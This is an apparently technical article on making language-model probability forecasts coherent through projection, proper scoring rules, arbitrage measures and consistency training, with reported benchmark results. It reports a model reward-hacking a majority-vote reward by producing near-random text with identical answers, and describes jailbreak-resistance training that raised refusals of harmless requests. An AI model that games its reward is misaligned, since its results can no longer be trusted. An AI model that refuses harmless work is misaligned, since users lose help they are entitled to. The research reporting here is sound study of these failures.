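Suppose the model gives rain a probability of 0.7 and no rain a probability of 0.5. These add up to 1.2. The squared-distance projection takes half of the excess from each, which gives 0.6 and 0.4. To score the forecasts, we add up the squared differences between the probabilities and the outcome:

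| Outcome | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.34 | 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 |
| No rain | 0.7² + 0.5² = 0.74 | 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72 |

The error falls by 0.02 in both cases, which is the squared distance the forecasts moved (0.1² + 0.1²). It falls because, by the Pythagorean inequality, projection brings the forecasts closer to every point of the polytope, including its corners.

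The guarantee for paraphrases assumes that an ideal model would treat two wordings alike, and it holds only on average over users' prompts. Here the actual outcome takes the place of the ideal model. That outcome is certain to be one of the corners, so the total score improves whichever corner it turns out to be.

The individual scores may not improve. If it rains, the squared error of the "rain" forecast rises from 0.09 to 0.16, while that of the "no rain" forecast falls from 0.25 to 0.16. No correction is guaranteed to improve a single forecast of an uncertain event, because lowering the probability increases the error if the event happens and raising it increases the error if it doesn't.

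When the constraint is an inequality, the gain can exceed the guaranteed minimum. The earlier forecast gave a team a 50% chance of winning the World Cup but only a 40% chance of surviving the group stage. The projection changes both to 45%. The total squared error falls by 0.005 if the team wins the tournament or goes out in the group stage, but by 0.105 if it survives the group stage and loses later.

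The guarantee fails if someone has misjudged how the statements are related. For example, if "rain" refers to Monday and "no rain" to Tuesday, both can come true. If they do, changing their probabilities from 0.7 and 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.4 raises the total squared error from 0.34 to 0.52.

### From squared error to every proper scoring rule

Bruno de Finetti, a pioneer of subjective probability, proved that when error is measured by squared error, for any incoherent forecast there is a coherent one with lower total error in every possible world. He also proved that no other forecast does at least as well as a coherent one in every world.

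*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) extends this to all continuous proper scoring rules. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters minimise their expected penalty only by stating the probabilities they believe. For example, someone who believes that an event has a 60% chance expects a squared-error penalty of 0.24 for saying 60% and 0.2425 for saying 65%. The absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not a proper score, because the same person would expect a penalty of 0.48 for saying 60% but only 0.47 for saying 65%.

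The proof uses the same geometry as the theorem for models. Every proper scoring rule corresponds to a convex function, and the total penalty equals the Bregman divergence of the outcome from the forecast, plus a term that doesn't depend on the forecast. If the forecast lies outside the polytope, projecting it under that divergence brings it closer to every corner, which lowers the penalty in every world. Log loss needs an extra argument, because the penalty is infinite when an event that was given zero probability occurs.

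The projection has to use a divergence that matches the scoring rule. For log loss, we use the KL divergence of each yes-or-no forecast, and the projection changes the rain forecasts to about 0.604 and 0.396. The total log loss then falls by 0.043 nats whether or not it rains.

The theorem also shows that once the forecasts are coherent, any further change makes the total score worse in at least one possible world, so improving them further requires evidence about which world is likely.

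### Correcting people's estimates

Psychologists tried correcting people's probability judgments before anyone applied the method to language models. Osherson, Lane and colleagues, in *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment*, asked college students to estimate the chances of simple and complex weather events. None of the students gave coherent answers, but an optimisation procedure found coherent probabilities close to their estimates.

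In *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance* (2006), Osherson and Vardi combine probability estimates from a panel whose members judge different but overlapping events. The combined estimates will probably be incoherent even if every member is careful, so Osherson and Vardi revise them into one coherent set meant to represent the group's expertise. Simple averaging is harder to use here because it requires every expert to be coherent and to answer every question (*Aggregating forecasts of chance from incoherent and abstaining experts*).

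A developer who samples several sets of answers from a model can average them before or after correcting them, and the order can change the result. Suppose one sample gives a team a 70% chance of winning a tournament and a 50% chance of reaching the final, while another gives 30% and 50%. Averaging them gives 50% for both, which is coherent. But if we first correct the incoherent sample to 60% and 60% and then average, we get 45% and 55%. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) studies when such differences arise, for both arithmetic and geometric averages.

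### Arbitrage against a forecaster

Incoherent probabilities also let a trader make a guaranteed profit. If a model would pay 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 50 cents for one worth $1 if it doesn't, a trader can sell it both tickets for $1.20 and pay out exactly $1. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) measures incoherence by the largest profit that a trader can guarantee per dollar staked, which is 10 cents here.

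Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use a different kind of market. A trader who changes a stated probability from q to p earns log p − log q if the event happens, and log(1 − p) − log(1 − q) if it doesn't. Their measure of inconsistency is the largest total profit that the trader can guarantee by changing the probabilities. For a statement with probability a and its negation with probability b, it is

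−2 log[√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)]

For 0.7 and 0.5, this gives 0.043, the same as the guaranteed reduction in log loss. The two match because the trader's profit is the drop in log loss, and projection gives the largest guaranteed drop, as we saw earlier. For negation, "or" and implication, the trader's best prices are therefore the KL projection of the model's probabilities. For conditional probabilities, the trader still has a guaranteed profit, but the coherent answers do not form a convex set.

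Paleka and colleagues tested forecasters built on eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini. For each of ten rules, most forecasters answered 500 groups of related questions, based on prediction markets and news articles. A forecaster failed a group if its answers allowed a guaranteed profit of at least 0.01, which corresponds to giving a statement 50% and its negation 60%. On the prediction-market questions, o1-mini failed 58% of the negation groups, 48% of the "or" groups and 27% of the implication groups.

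More consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The correlation between average inconsistency and squared error was 0.62 on the market questions and 0.49 on the news questions. It varied widely between rules, and for negation on the news questions it was −0.36. Part of the overall correlation may arise because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

The researchers then built ArbitrageForecaster to make a forecaster consistent. For each question, it generates related questions, asks a base model about all of them, finds the arbitrage prices and returns the corrected probability for the original question. With GPT-4o-mini as the base model, its forecasts became more consistent on the rules it used, but not reliably more accurate or more consistent on other rules.

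This result is consistent with Predd and colleagues' theorem, which covers the total score for a group of questions, whereas ArbitrageForecaster keeps only one corrected answer from each group. It also generates a new group for every question, so the corrected answers may still conflict. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, the base model answers 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to its paraphrase and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The corrected answers to the first two are about 0.55 and 0.65, so the gap between them is as large as before.

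### How much there is to gain from newer models

For a statement and its negation, the squared-distance projection reduces the total squared error by half the square of the amount by which the two probabilities' sum exceeds 1. The reduction is exactly this amount, rather than at least this amount, because the constraint is an equation. If the probabilities add up to 1.1, the error falls by 0.005. If they add up to 1.01, it falls by only 0.00005, so a violation one tenth the size gives one hundredth of the reduction.

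Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, used 160 short texts, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applied. They asked separately whether each label applied and whether it didn't. For Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, the sum of the two answers differed from 1 by 0.064 on average. Correcting a difference of that size lowers the total squared error by only 0.002. Jev's probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average, and correcting an excess of 0.14 across three statements lowers the total squared error by about 0.007.

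Some of the incoherence in the probabilities of Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, comes from how the researchers obtained them. The probabilities missed coherence by 0.293 when the researchers read them from the first word of the model's answer, but by 0.122 when they asked the model to write them down. With the first method, the model answered no to both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs.

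More complicated rules expose larger conflicts. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven models for the probability of an event, such as a claim being true. In separate calls, he asked for the probability of each possible hidden cause and the probability of the event given each cause. The law of total probability combines these answers into a second estimate of the event's probability. The two estimates differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Replacing two estimates of the same probability that differ by 1.5 points with their average reduces their total squared error by about 0.0001.

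The gaps were more useful as a warning that an answer might be inaccurate. Depending on the model, direct answers with large gaps were on average 2.2 to 4.8 times further from the truth, in log-odds, than those with small gaps. The more reliable estimate also varied by model. When Gemini 3.8 Flash's estimates conflicted badly, the combined estimate was closer to the truth in 64% of cases, but for Claude Haiku 5.5 the direct answer had the smaller average error. A developer who knows which estimate is better for a model could give it more weight in the projection. The guarantee would then apply to the total score computed with those weights.

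In other tests, results also depended on which consistency rule was checked. In *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 never gave "A and B" a higher probability than A in 50 items. But when probabilities should have risen or fallen steadily across a series of questions, it got the order wrong 29% of the time. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, report that models gave lower confidence to logically easier questions 31% of the time. Common methods for improving calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, left such violations unchanged.

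Li and colleagues also point out that a system could pass all their tests by giving each label a probability of 1/3 and its negation 2/3, regardless of the text.

### Projecting real forecasts

*Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) gives an example in which projection reduces the total error but makes a perfect forecast worse. A forecaster always gives an event a probability of 1 when it happens and 0 when it doesn't, but always gives 0.5 as the probability that it won't happen. Projecting these answers halves the total squared error from 0.25 to 0.125, but changes the perfect forecasts of 1 and 0 to 0.75 and 0.25.

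In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested projection on 1,587 questions about future events from the ForecastBench benchmark. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote related questions covering its negation, a set of mutually exclusive alternatives, and a series of events that each imply the next. Each group had about seven questions on average, including the original. GPT-5.1 answered them all using web search.

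Squared-distance projection removed every violation and lowered the mean squared error on the original questions by 2.8%, from 0.152 to about 0.147. The theorem did not guarantee this improvement, since it covers whole groups of questions, not the original questions alone.

We can also use the averages that Yuan and colleagues report to calculate the effect of projecting each question with only its negation. GPT-5.1's mean squared error was 0.152 on the original questions and 0.176 on their negations. Projecting each pair would bring both errors to about 0.152, so almost all of the guaranteed gain would go to the negations, which nobody had originally asked about.

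Asking GPT-5.1 the same question ten times and averaging the answers reduced the error by 6.6%. For a user who wants one accurate forecast, repeating the question may therefore be a better use of the extra computing than asking related questions.

Yuan and colleagues' own method reduced the error by 9.3%. They fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to read the forecasts in a group along with GPT-5.1's reasoning and then produce new probabilities. Without the reasoning, the reduction was only 2.7%, about the same as with projection. This suggests that the reasoning helps identify which of two conflicting forecasts is better. Training the model required labels, in this case the outcomes of past events.

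The fine-tuned model also retained 10% to 17% of the original inconsistency, depending on the rule. Projecting its forecasts would remove the rest without raising the total squared error of any group. Asking GPT-5.1 to reconcile its own forecasts made them perfectly consistent but raised their error by 4%.

### Choosing between true and false

Some methods make a model's statements consistent without projecting its probabilities. ConCoRD, introduced in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (2022), takes a model's candidate answers to several questions and uses a second model to estimate which answers imply or contradict one another. It then picks the combination of answers that best fits both the first model's confidence and these estimated relations. This improved performance on several question-answering tasks without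 fine-tuning.

Picking one answer to each question is a discrete problem. The allowed results are separate points, like the corners of the polytope without the space between them, so the set isn't convex. In the rain example, a method that has to choose would probably pick "rain", giving probabilities of 1 and 0. The total squared error would fall from 0.34 to 0 if it rains but rise from 0.74 to 2 if it doesn't. This can be a good choice for a user who needs a definite answer, but it doesn't have projection's guarantee.

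*Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) presents LoCo-LMs, which are models fine-tuned on facts and logical rules. Their training uses the semantic loss from *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017). This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the statements obey the rule when each is independently set to true or false at random, using the model's probabilities.

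Exactly one of the statements "rain" and "no rain" must be true. With probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, the chance of this is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.693. The coherent probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 have a loss of 0.654, but 0.5 and 0.5, which are also coherent, have the same loss as the original pair. The loss is zero only at (1, 0) and (0, 1), so minimizing it favors certainty as well as consistency. It is also not convex, since the average of those two points, (0.5, 0.5), has a loss of 0.693.

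LoCo-LMs were more factual and more consistent than both the original model and a variant of ConCoRD, including on subjects that did not appear in training. They also did better than ordinarily fine-tuned models when training data was scarce. More recently, *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) tested semantic loss on a range of tasks and found that it had almost no effect on accuracy on average, though it helped with heavily constrained tasks such as sudoku.

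The table compares the methods.

| Method | Kind of problem | Guaranteed gain in every outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Squared-distance or KL projection | Convex | Yes, for the total matching score |
| ArbitrageForecaster with negation, "or" or implication | Convex for each group, but keeps one answer | No, not for that answer |
| ConCoRD | Discrete choice | No |
| LoCo-LMs | Non-convex training | No |
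| Yuan and colleagues' fine-tuned model | Non-convex training | No |

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, apply the rules to a model's internal representations instead of its answers. They train a second network on these representations and require its outputs to follow the rule that the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 1, or similar additive rules. The resulting probabilities were more coherent than the ones the model stated, and close to the true ones. The method requires access to the model's internals and doesn't project the stated probabilities.

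### More statements, more corners

A set of n statements can have up to 2ⁿ possible worlds. Ten statements can have 1,024 and thirty can have more than a billion, so software can't always list the corners. Using the faces instead doesn't avoid the problem, because there can be a great many of those too, and Hess and Levine note that they are harder to describe than the corners. In general, even deciding whether a list of probabilities is coherent is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every set of statements.

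Many useful sets are much simpler. Thirty statements that a candidate will win by at least 1%, at least 2%, and so on up to 30% allow only 31 possible worlds, because each statement implies the one before it. If the statements instead describe thirty mutually exclusive outcomes, one of which must happen, there are only thirty possible worlds. The projection is easy to compute for such sets. For other combinations of rules, software can project onto one rule at a time, using Dykstra's correction when some of the rules are inequalities.

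A developer can also leave out some of the rules, but the projection may then miss a conflict. Suppose a model gives each of three candidates a 50% chance of winning an election that only one can win. Any two of these chances add up to 100%, which the pairwise rules allow, so projecting with those rules alone would change nothing. All three add up to 150%, and adding the rule that their total can't exceed 100% would lower each chance to about 33%.

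As with doubtful paraphrase pairs, leaving out a rule is safe but may miss some improvement, while adding a false rule can exclude the outcome that actually occurs. Yuan and colleagues used a language model to filter out groups of questions with the wrong logical relationship, then checked 50 of the remaining groups for each type of rule by hand. They found no errors, so with 95% confidence, fewer than about 6% of the remaining groups of each type are wrong.

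## What experiments show about reliability and performance

The 2025 paper by Mohri and colleagues contains no experiments and leaves benchmark tests to future work. The first results came in their follow-up paper in April 2026. They trained three small language models without giving them any correct answers, and all three improved at grade-school mathematics, by 3.18 to 9.18 percentage points. They did not report whether the models answered paraphrases more consistently or got worse at other tasks. The evidence on both questions comes from related kinds of consistency training, which, like the method in the follow-up paper, don't compute an exact projection.

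### Three models trained on their own answers

Mohri and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, all released in 2024 with three to four billion parameters. They trained each model with Coherence-GRPO, which rewards the most common answer across a question and its paraphrase, and with Pairwise-GRPO, which rewards replies that resemble the other replies. They then tested the models on 1,319 new GSM8K questions without random sampling. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

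| Model | Untrained | Coherence-GRPO | Pairwise-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 75.06 | 80.36 (+5.30) | 79.61 (+4.55) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66.19 | 69.37 (+3.18) | 72.71 (+6.52) |
| Phi-3-mini | 73.69 | 81.50 (+7.81) | 82.87 (+9.18) |

The gains range from 42 to 121 more correct answers. Each score has a 95% confidence interval of roughly ±2.5 points. The intervals before and after training don't overlap in five of the six comparisons. They overlap for Llama with Coherence-GRPO, so that gain could be partly luck. These intervals account only for chance in which test questions were chosen. Training again with a different random seed might also change the scores, and Mohri and colleagues don't report repeated runs.

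Phi-3 improved the most, although it trained on fewer than half as many replies as the other models. To save computation, the researchers gave it one pair of questions per step instead of two, and 24 replies per prompt instead of 32. Its large gain may mean that it already had the ability to solve many of the problems it had been getting wrong.

Results on the TriviaQA question set were more mixed. Exact match counts a reply as correct only if it is identical to an accepted answer, while F1 gives partial credit for shared words.

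| Model | Measure | Untrained | Coherence-GRPO | Pairwise-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Exact match | 32.95 | 32.90 | 35.32 |
| | F1 | 39.70 | 39.62 | 40.28 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Exact match | 39.12 | 40.25 | 47.85 |
| | F1 | 48.56 | 49.35 | 53.52 |
| Phi-3-mini | Exact match | 32.03 | 32.00 | 45.50 |
| | F1 | 42.76 | 42.79 | 50.51 |

Pairwise-GRPO raised Phi-3's exact-match score by 13.47 points, or 42.06% of its starting value. Coherence-GRPO helped Llama slightly and caused negligible losses in the other two models. This may be because a vote works only if the software counts equivalent answers as the same. Replies such as "JFK" and "John F. Kennedy" could split the vote, whereas Pairwise-GRPO can treat them as similar.

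The F1 scores suggest that much of the gain on TriviaQA came from the form of the answers. If a model replaces a completely wrong answer with an exact match, both measures rise by the same amount. But Phi-3's F1 rose by only 7.75 points, and Llama's by 4.96 compared with 8.73 for exact match. Many of the newly matched answers therefore probably had some of the right words already. For example, a model that used to reply "Paris, France" and now replies "Paris" gains a full point on exact match and only a third of a point on F1, although it knows no more than before. (Another possibility is that some of the answers that still don't match lost partial credit.)

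### Whether the answers became more consistent

A developer could test whether training made the models more consistent by asking them new questions in several wordings, before and after training, and comparing the answers. Mohri and colleagues don't report such a test. They report only accuracy, and not log loss, which is the quantity the improvement theorem covers.

We can still work out how much inconsistency their explanation would require. Suppose that for a share c of the questions, exactly one of two wordings gets the right answer, and that the original wording is the right one in half of these conflicts. If training settles a fraction r of the conflicts correctly, accuracy on the original wording rises by c(r − ½). To produce Phi-3's gain of 9.18 points on GSM8K, c would have to be 37% if training settled three-quarters of the conflicts correctly, and 18% even if it settled them all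 correctly.

Such figures are possible for a small model, since Faghih and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, received conflicting grades on 15% of GSM8K questions. But if Phi-3 received conflicting grades on less than 18% of questions, something other than agreement between wordings caused part of the gain.

The follow-up paper also includes a synthetic test with 10,000 possible texts that lead to ten possible answers. A wrong answer earns 8 points in an easy round and none in a hard one, and a correct answer earns one point more. GRPO compares replies within a round, where a correct answer always scores higher than a wrong one, and it reached 100% accuracy. A version of the older REINFORCE algorithm instead subtracted a running average of about 4 from every reward. This left wrong answers in easy rounds with higher scores than correct answers in hard ones, and accuracy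 levelled off at about 80%. The result supports comparing replies within a group, but it isn't evidence about coherence, because the test has no paraphrases and its rewards depend on the correct answer.

### Voting across paraphrases or on one wording

In their language model experiments, Mohri and colleagues compared their methods only with the untrained model, so we can't tell whether the paraphrases helped or whether a majority vote on a single wording would have done as well. In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested this with a similar method. They had a model answer a question and a paraphrase of it, then used the majority answer to each wording as the label for the other.

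In the example with "yes" probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, the original wording would get the label "no" and the paraphrase the label "yes". Training would then pull the two probabilities towards each other. Once one of them crossed 0.5, both wordings would get the same label, and training would push both probabilities further towards that answer. So this method also replaces the disagreement with a confident answer, rather than the compromise that a projection would give.

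The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base on competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset and tested it on eight benchmarks. The table shows five of them, including tests of code reasoning (CRUX), instruction following (IFEval) and general knowledge (MMLU-Pro).

| Training signal | MATH-500 | GSM8K | CRUX | IFEval | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4 | 27.82 | 54.75 | 50.89 | 52.92 |
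| Correct answers | 82.6 | 87.26 | 63.25 | 52.78 | 57.11 |
| Votes on one wording | 79.8 | 89.76 | 63.38 | 51.80 | 56.93 |
| Votes across paraphrases | 81.2 | 93.70 | 66.00 | 55.79 | 59.95 |
| Votes by a slow teacher | 80.8 | 92.42 | 62.83 | 60.70 | 57.50 |

On seven of the eight benchmarks, voting across paraphrases did better than voting on one wording, but some of the differences are small. The 1.4-point lead on MATH-500, for instance, amounts to seven questions. Most of the improvement over the untrained model also appears without paraphrases, so comparing only with the untrained model would greatly overestimate their benefit.

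None of these scores were lower than before this training, even on tasks that have little to do with mathematics. This is the most direct evidence that training on paraphrase votes can leave other abilities intact, but it comes from a base model that had not yet been trained as an assistant. Such a model has more to gain from almost any training than the models Mohri and colleagues used.

The slow teacher in the last row is a copy of the model that changes gradually during training. It answers the original question several times, and its majority answer becomes the label. This is a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns from another version of itself. The slow teacher did almost as well as paraphrase voting on the two mathematics benchmarks in the table, and better on instruction following. It is therefore possible to improve on simple majority voting without paraphrases.

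### Training a model to ignore irrelevant text

A developer sometimes knows which of two prompts the model handles better. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) used this knowledge in experiments at Google DeepMind, described in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. They took a clean question and added text that should not affect the reply, such as a user's preference for a wrong answer. They then trained the model to give the altered question the same reply it had given the clean one.

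Projection would choose the same target if it gave all the weight to the clean wording. As with Unsupervised Data Augmentation, the training changes only the reply to the other wording, so it can't correct a mistake in the reply to the clean one.

The researchers measured how often each model resisted a wrong answer suggested by the user. They also measured accuracy on the unaltered questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

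| Model | Resisted the suggestion | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% → 61.7% | 61.0% → 61.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% → 80.0% | 76.9% → 78.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% → 74.0% | 65.9% → 66.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% → 79.5% | 81.4% → 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% → 89.2% | 90.3% → 89.1% |

All five models became more reliable in the way they were trained to be. Four kept or slightly improved their accuracy, while Gemini lost 1.2 points. For each model, the researchers used validation data to choose the best of several training runs, so a developer who trains only once may get worse results.

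One comparison suggests that it matters whose replies a model learns from. Training Gemini on older replies from GPT-3.5 Turbo lowered its MMLU accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4% and made it resist wrong suggestions less often. This supports the idea behind projection that staying close to the baseline model preserves its knowledge.

The side effects were larger when Irpan and colleagues used the same method against jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request. On one test, the share of attacks that succeeded against Gemini fell from 67.8% to 2.9%. But the model also refused more harmless requests that looked harmful. The share it answered fell from 89.5% to 77.9% on one set of such requests and from 98.1% to 73.1% on another. The researchers chose these requests to be difficult, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals. They expect that adding harmless requests to the training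 data would help.

After the jailbreak training, Gemini's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 85.4%. If that test had the same setup as the one in the table, the model's accuracy fell by almost five points.

A second version of the method trained the model's internal activations, rather than its words, to match. This version had little effect on how often Gemini answered harmless requests in one of the two sets, but it stopped far fewer attacks than the first version. Developers may therefore have to choose between enforcing a consistency requirement strongly and limiting its side effects.

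### Gains followed by collapse

Training on majority votes can fail badly if it continues too long. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems. The model produced 32 replies to each question and got a reward for each one that agreed with the majority. The researchers tested it on problems from other competitions.

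At its best, the model was about twice as accurate as before training. On two of the three datasets, its peak accuracy matched that of a model trained with correct answers. On DAPO, the hardest dataset, it reached about 75% of that model's final performance after 400 to 600 steps, and then its accuracy collapsed.

The reward jumped at the same time because the model had learned an easier way to make its answers agree. It produced almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every question. Shafayat and colleagues had included a penalty for moving away from the original model, but it was too weak to prevent the collapse.

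*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested majority-vote rewards on several models and subjects. It reports that only a model specialised in mathematics remained stable under long training, and only with majority voting. When rewarded for confidence instead, even that model collapsed after about 200 steps.

Mohri and colleagues report results only after 3,200 steps, so we don't know whether their models were still improving. Their runs used at most 6,400 questions, about as many as Shafayat and colleagues' model had seen when its accuracy on DAPO peaked. However, Mohri and colleagues used GSM8K, which is much easier than DAPO, and a penalty weight of 0.02 instead of Shafayat and colleagues' 0.001. These weights aren't directly comparable, because the training methods scale rewards differently. Shafayat and colleagues also saw a collapse on the easier MATH problems,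 but only after more than two passes through the data.

Several precautions helped. Known answers to 1% of the questions in DAPO were enough to show when to stop training. Training on the easiest third of the problems kept the model stable for three full passes, even when the researchers picked those problems by how strongly the model's own answers agreed. The model also remained stable when its labels came from the untrained model's votes and never changed. With fixed labels, giving the same answer to every question no longer earns a high reward.

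### Sharpening, and errors that cancel

A simple explanation for these gains is sharpening, Huang and colleagues' term for training that moves a model's probability towards the replies it already rates most highly. With a majority-vote reward, a reply's rating is how often its answer appears. If a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, a majority vote over many samples is almost always right. After training, a single reply can be as accurate as the vote.

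*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, if we consider each question alone, a majority-vote reward can never make a model more accurate than its own votes were before training.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found that most, but not all, of the gain was sharpening. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same mathematics problems, once with majority votes and once with correct answers. The table shows the gains on MATH-500 after 20 steps.

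| Measure | Trained on votes | Trained on correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single reply | +23.7 points | +26.2 points |
| Accuracy of a vote among 64 replies | +2.6 points | +9.9 points |

Training on answers chosen by vote improved single replies about nine-tenths as much as training on correct answers did, but it improved the result of a vote among many replies only about a quarter as much. It would therefore be almost as useful as training on correct answers for a user who reads one reply, but much less useful for a user who already takes a vote.

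Even so, the model learned to solve some problems that its majority vote had got wrong. Before training, the majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems. After training, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce. Only about 4% of the majority answers that had been correct became wrong. The model had not trained on these problems, so it must have improved through practice on others.

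Training can improve a model even when some labels are wrong, because all questions share the same parameters. In most of the models that Wilson and colleagues examined, a question's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. The rest came from other questions in the same update. If wrong labels push the parameters in unrelated directions, their effects largely cancel, while the effects of correct labels add up because they push in a partly shared direction.

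Let B be the number of questions in an update and ε the share with wrong labels. If the errors are unrelated, their size relative to the correct part of the update is

√ε · (s_e/s_g) / √(1 + (B − 1)ρ_g)

Here s_e and s_g are the typical sizes of an error and of a correct contribution from one question, and ρ_g measures how closely the correct contributions align. Wilson and colleagues measured an alignment of about 0.022 on questions with a correct majority. At that value, errors are about 2.6 times smaller relative to the correct contributions in an update with 256 questions than in an update with one question.

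Mohri and colleagues used at most two question pairs per update, so errors would hardly cancel within a single update, but they could still cancel over many updates. Wilson and colleagues found that errors from different steps were almost unrelated in nine steps of their own training, though they accumulated slightly faster than independent errors would.

Errors do not cancel out when many questions share the same kind of error. To test this, the researchers reversed some of the correct rewards and compared the resulting update with the true one, scoring 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated directions. Reversing 20% of the rewards at random left the score at about 1, but reversing the same share by a fixed rule based on reply length lowered it to 0.287.

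Some mistakes in consistency training are systematic, so collecting more questions would not remove them. A model that misreads negation will make similar errors on many questions, and a program that writes paraphrases may repeatedly drop the same kind of condition.

### Coherence across different questions

Qiu and colleagues explain self-improvement differently. They define coherence as how well a model's answers to all questions predict one another, and calculate it by asking the questions in sequence. The joint probability of the answers is

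P(a₁) × P(a₂ given a₁) × P(a₃ given a₁ and a₂) × …

The logarithm of this number is the coherence of the whole set. The negative of that logarithm is the set's description length, the number of bits needed to write down the answers using a code based on the model's predictions. A more coherent set therefore has a shorter description.

For example, suppose two claims contradict each other, and the model gives the first a 60% chance of being true. If we tell it that the first claim is true, it gives the second a 10% chance. Labelling the first true and the second false has a joint probability of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, which takes about 0.9 bits to describe. Labelling both true has a probability of 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and takes about 4.1 bits, so coherence optimization would choose the first set of labels.

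Their algorithm searches for a good set of answers by picking one question at a time and sampling a new answer to it, given the current answers to all the others. Unlike projection onto the constraint that paraphrases get the same answer, this can correct a mistake the model makes under every wording, because the answers to other questions may reveal it. But a false theory can also make a set of answers easy to predict. Qiu and colleagues prove that, for learning from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, the best worst-case guarantee of this kind comes from the prior closest to the process that produced the data. They argue that a pretrained model is the best available approximation to that prior. If the model is badly wrong about a subject, this argument gives little reason to expect accurate answers.

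Internal Coherence Maximization, a closely related method that Wen and colleagues introduced in 2025, also searches for answers that predict one another, but it scores each answer given all the others instead of only the earlier ones. According to Qiu and colleagues, it has matched fine-tuning on correct labels. This is strong evidence that a pretrained model can contain enough information to label a task. But the method uses relations between different questions, so the result doesn't show that making paraphrases agree would extract that information.

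Qiu and colleagues describe their experiments as preliminary. Measures based on coherence indicated truthfulness better than a language model judge's verdicts did, and comparisons between priors agreed with their theory. They did not directly compare coherence with other ways of favoring simple sets of answers, so the experiments don't establish that it is the best of them.

### Formatting and unrelated rewards

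Training can also raise a benchmark score by teaching a model to present its answers properly. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, before training, Qwen3-8B-Base solved 72.4% of the competition problems in MATH-500 but only 27.82% of the much easier problems in GSM8K. The scoring software probably often failed to find a usable answer in the model's GSM8K replies, since a model that could solve the harder problems can hardly have lacked the necessary arithmetic. After training on competition problems with majority votes, its GSM8K score was 89.76%, slightly higher than after training with correct answers.

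Mohri and colleagues used models that could already follow instructions and scored at least 66% on GSM8K before training, so formatting can't explain as large a change, but it could easily explain a few points. Replies were cut off after 512 tokens during training, so a model that learned to reach its answer sooner would have earned more reward without getting better at mathematics.

Shao and colleagues found in 2025 that Qwen models improve even when the reward is unrelated to the answer. Wilson and colleagues cite this finding as a limitation of their own training runs, which used only a Qwen model. The same limitation applies to Shafayat and colleagues' results.

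A peculiarity of Qwen models can't fully explain the gains Mohri and colleagues found on GSM8K, since Phi-3 gained more than Qwen with both methods and Llama gained more with one of them. But without a run that used random rewards, we can't tell how much each model would have improved from the training procedure alone.

### Designing a fair test

To find out whether consistency between paraphrases causes the gains, researchers would need to test it against the other explanations. The table lists a suitable comparison for each.

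| Possible cause of the gain | What to compare with |
|---|---|
| Majority voting on its own | Training on 64 replies to one wording instead of 32 to each of two |
| Sharpening | The untrained model's majority vote |
| Better formatting | A reward for any reply with a readable final answer |
| The training procedure itself | Random rewards |
| Luck in training | Several runs with different random seeds |

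Training with correct answers would show how much improvement is possible. Researchers should also test models from several families and continue some runs well past peak accuracy to see whether the models collapse.

GSM8K's 1,319 test questions are too few to reliably detect small differences between methods. Suppose that on 10% of the questions, one trained model is right and the other is wrong. The standard error of the difference in their accuracy is √(0.10/1,319), or about 0.9 points, so a difference of less than about 1.7 points could easily be chance. The two methods of Mohri and colleagues differ by only 0.75 points on Qwen.

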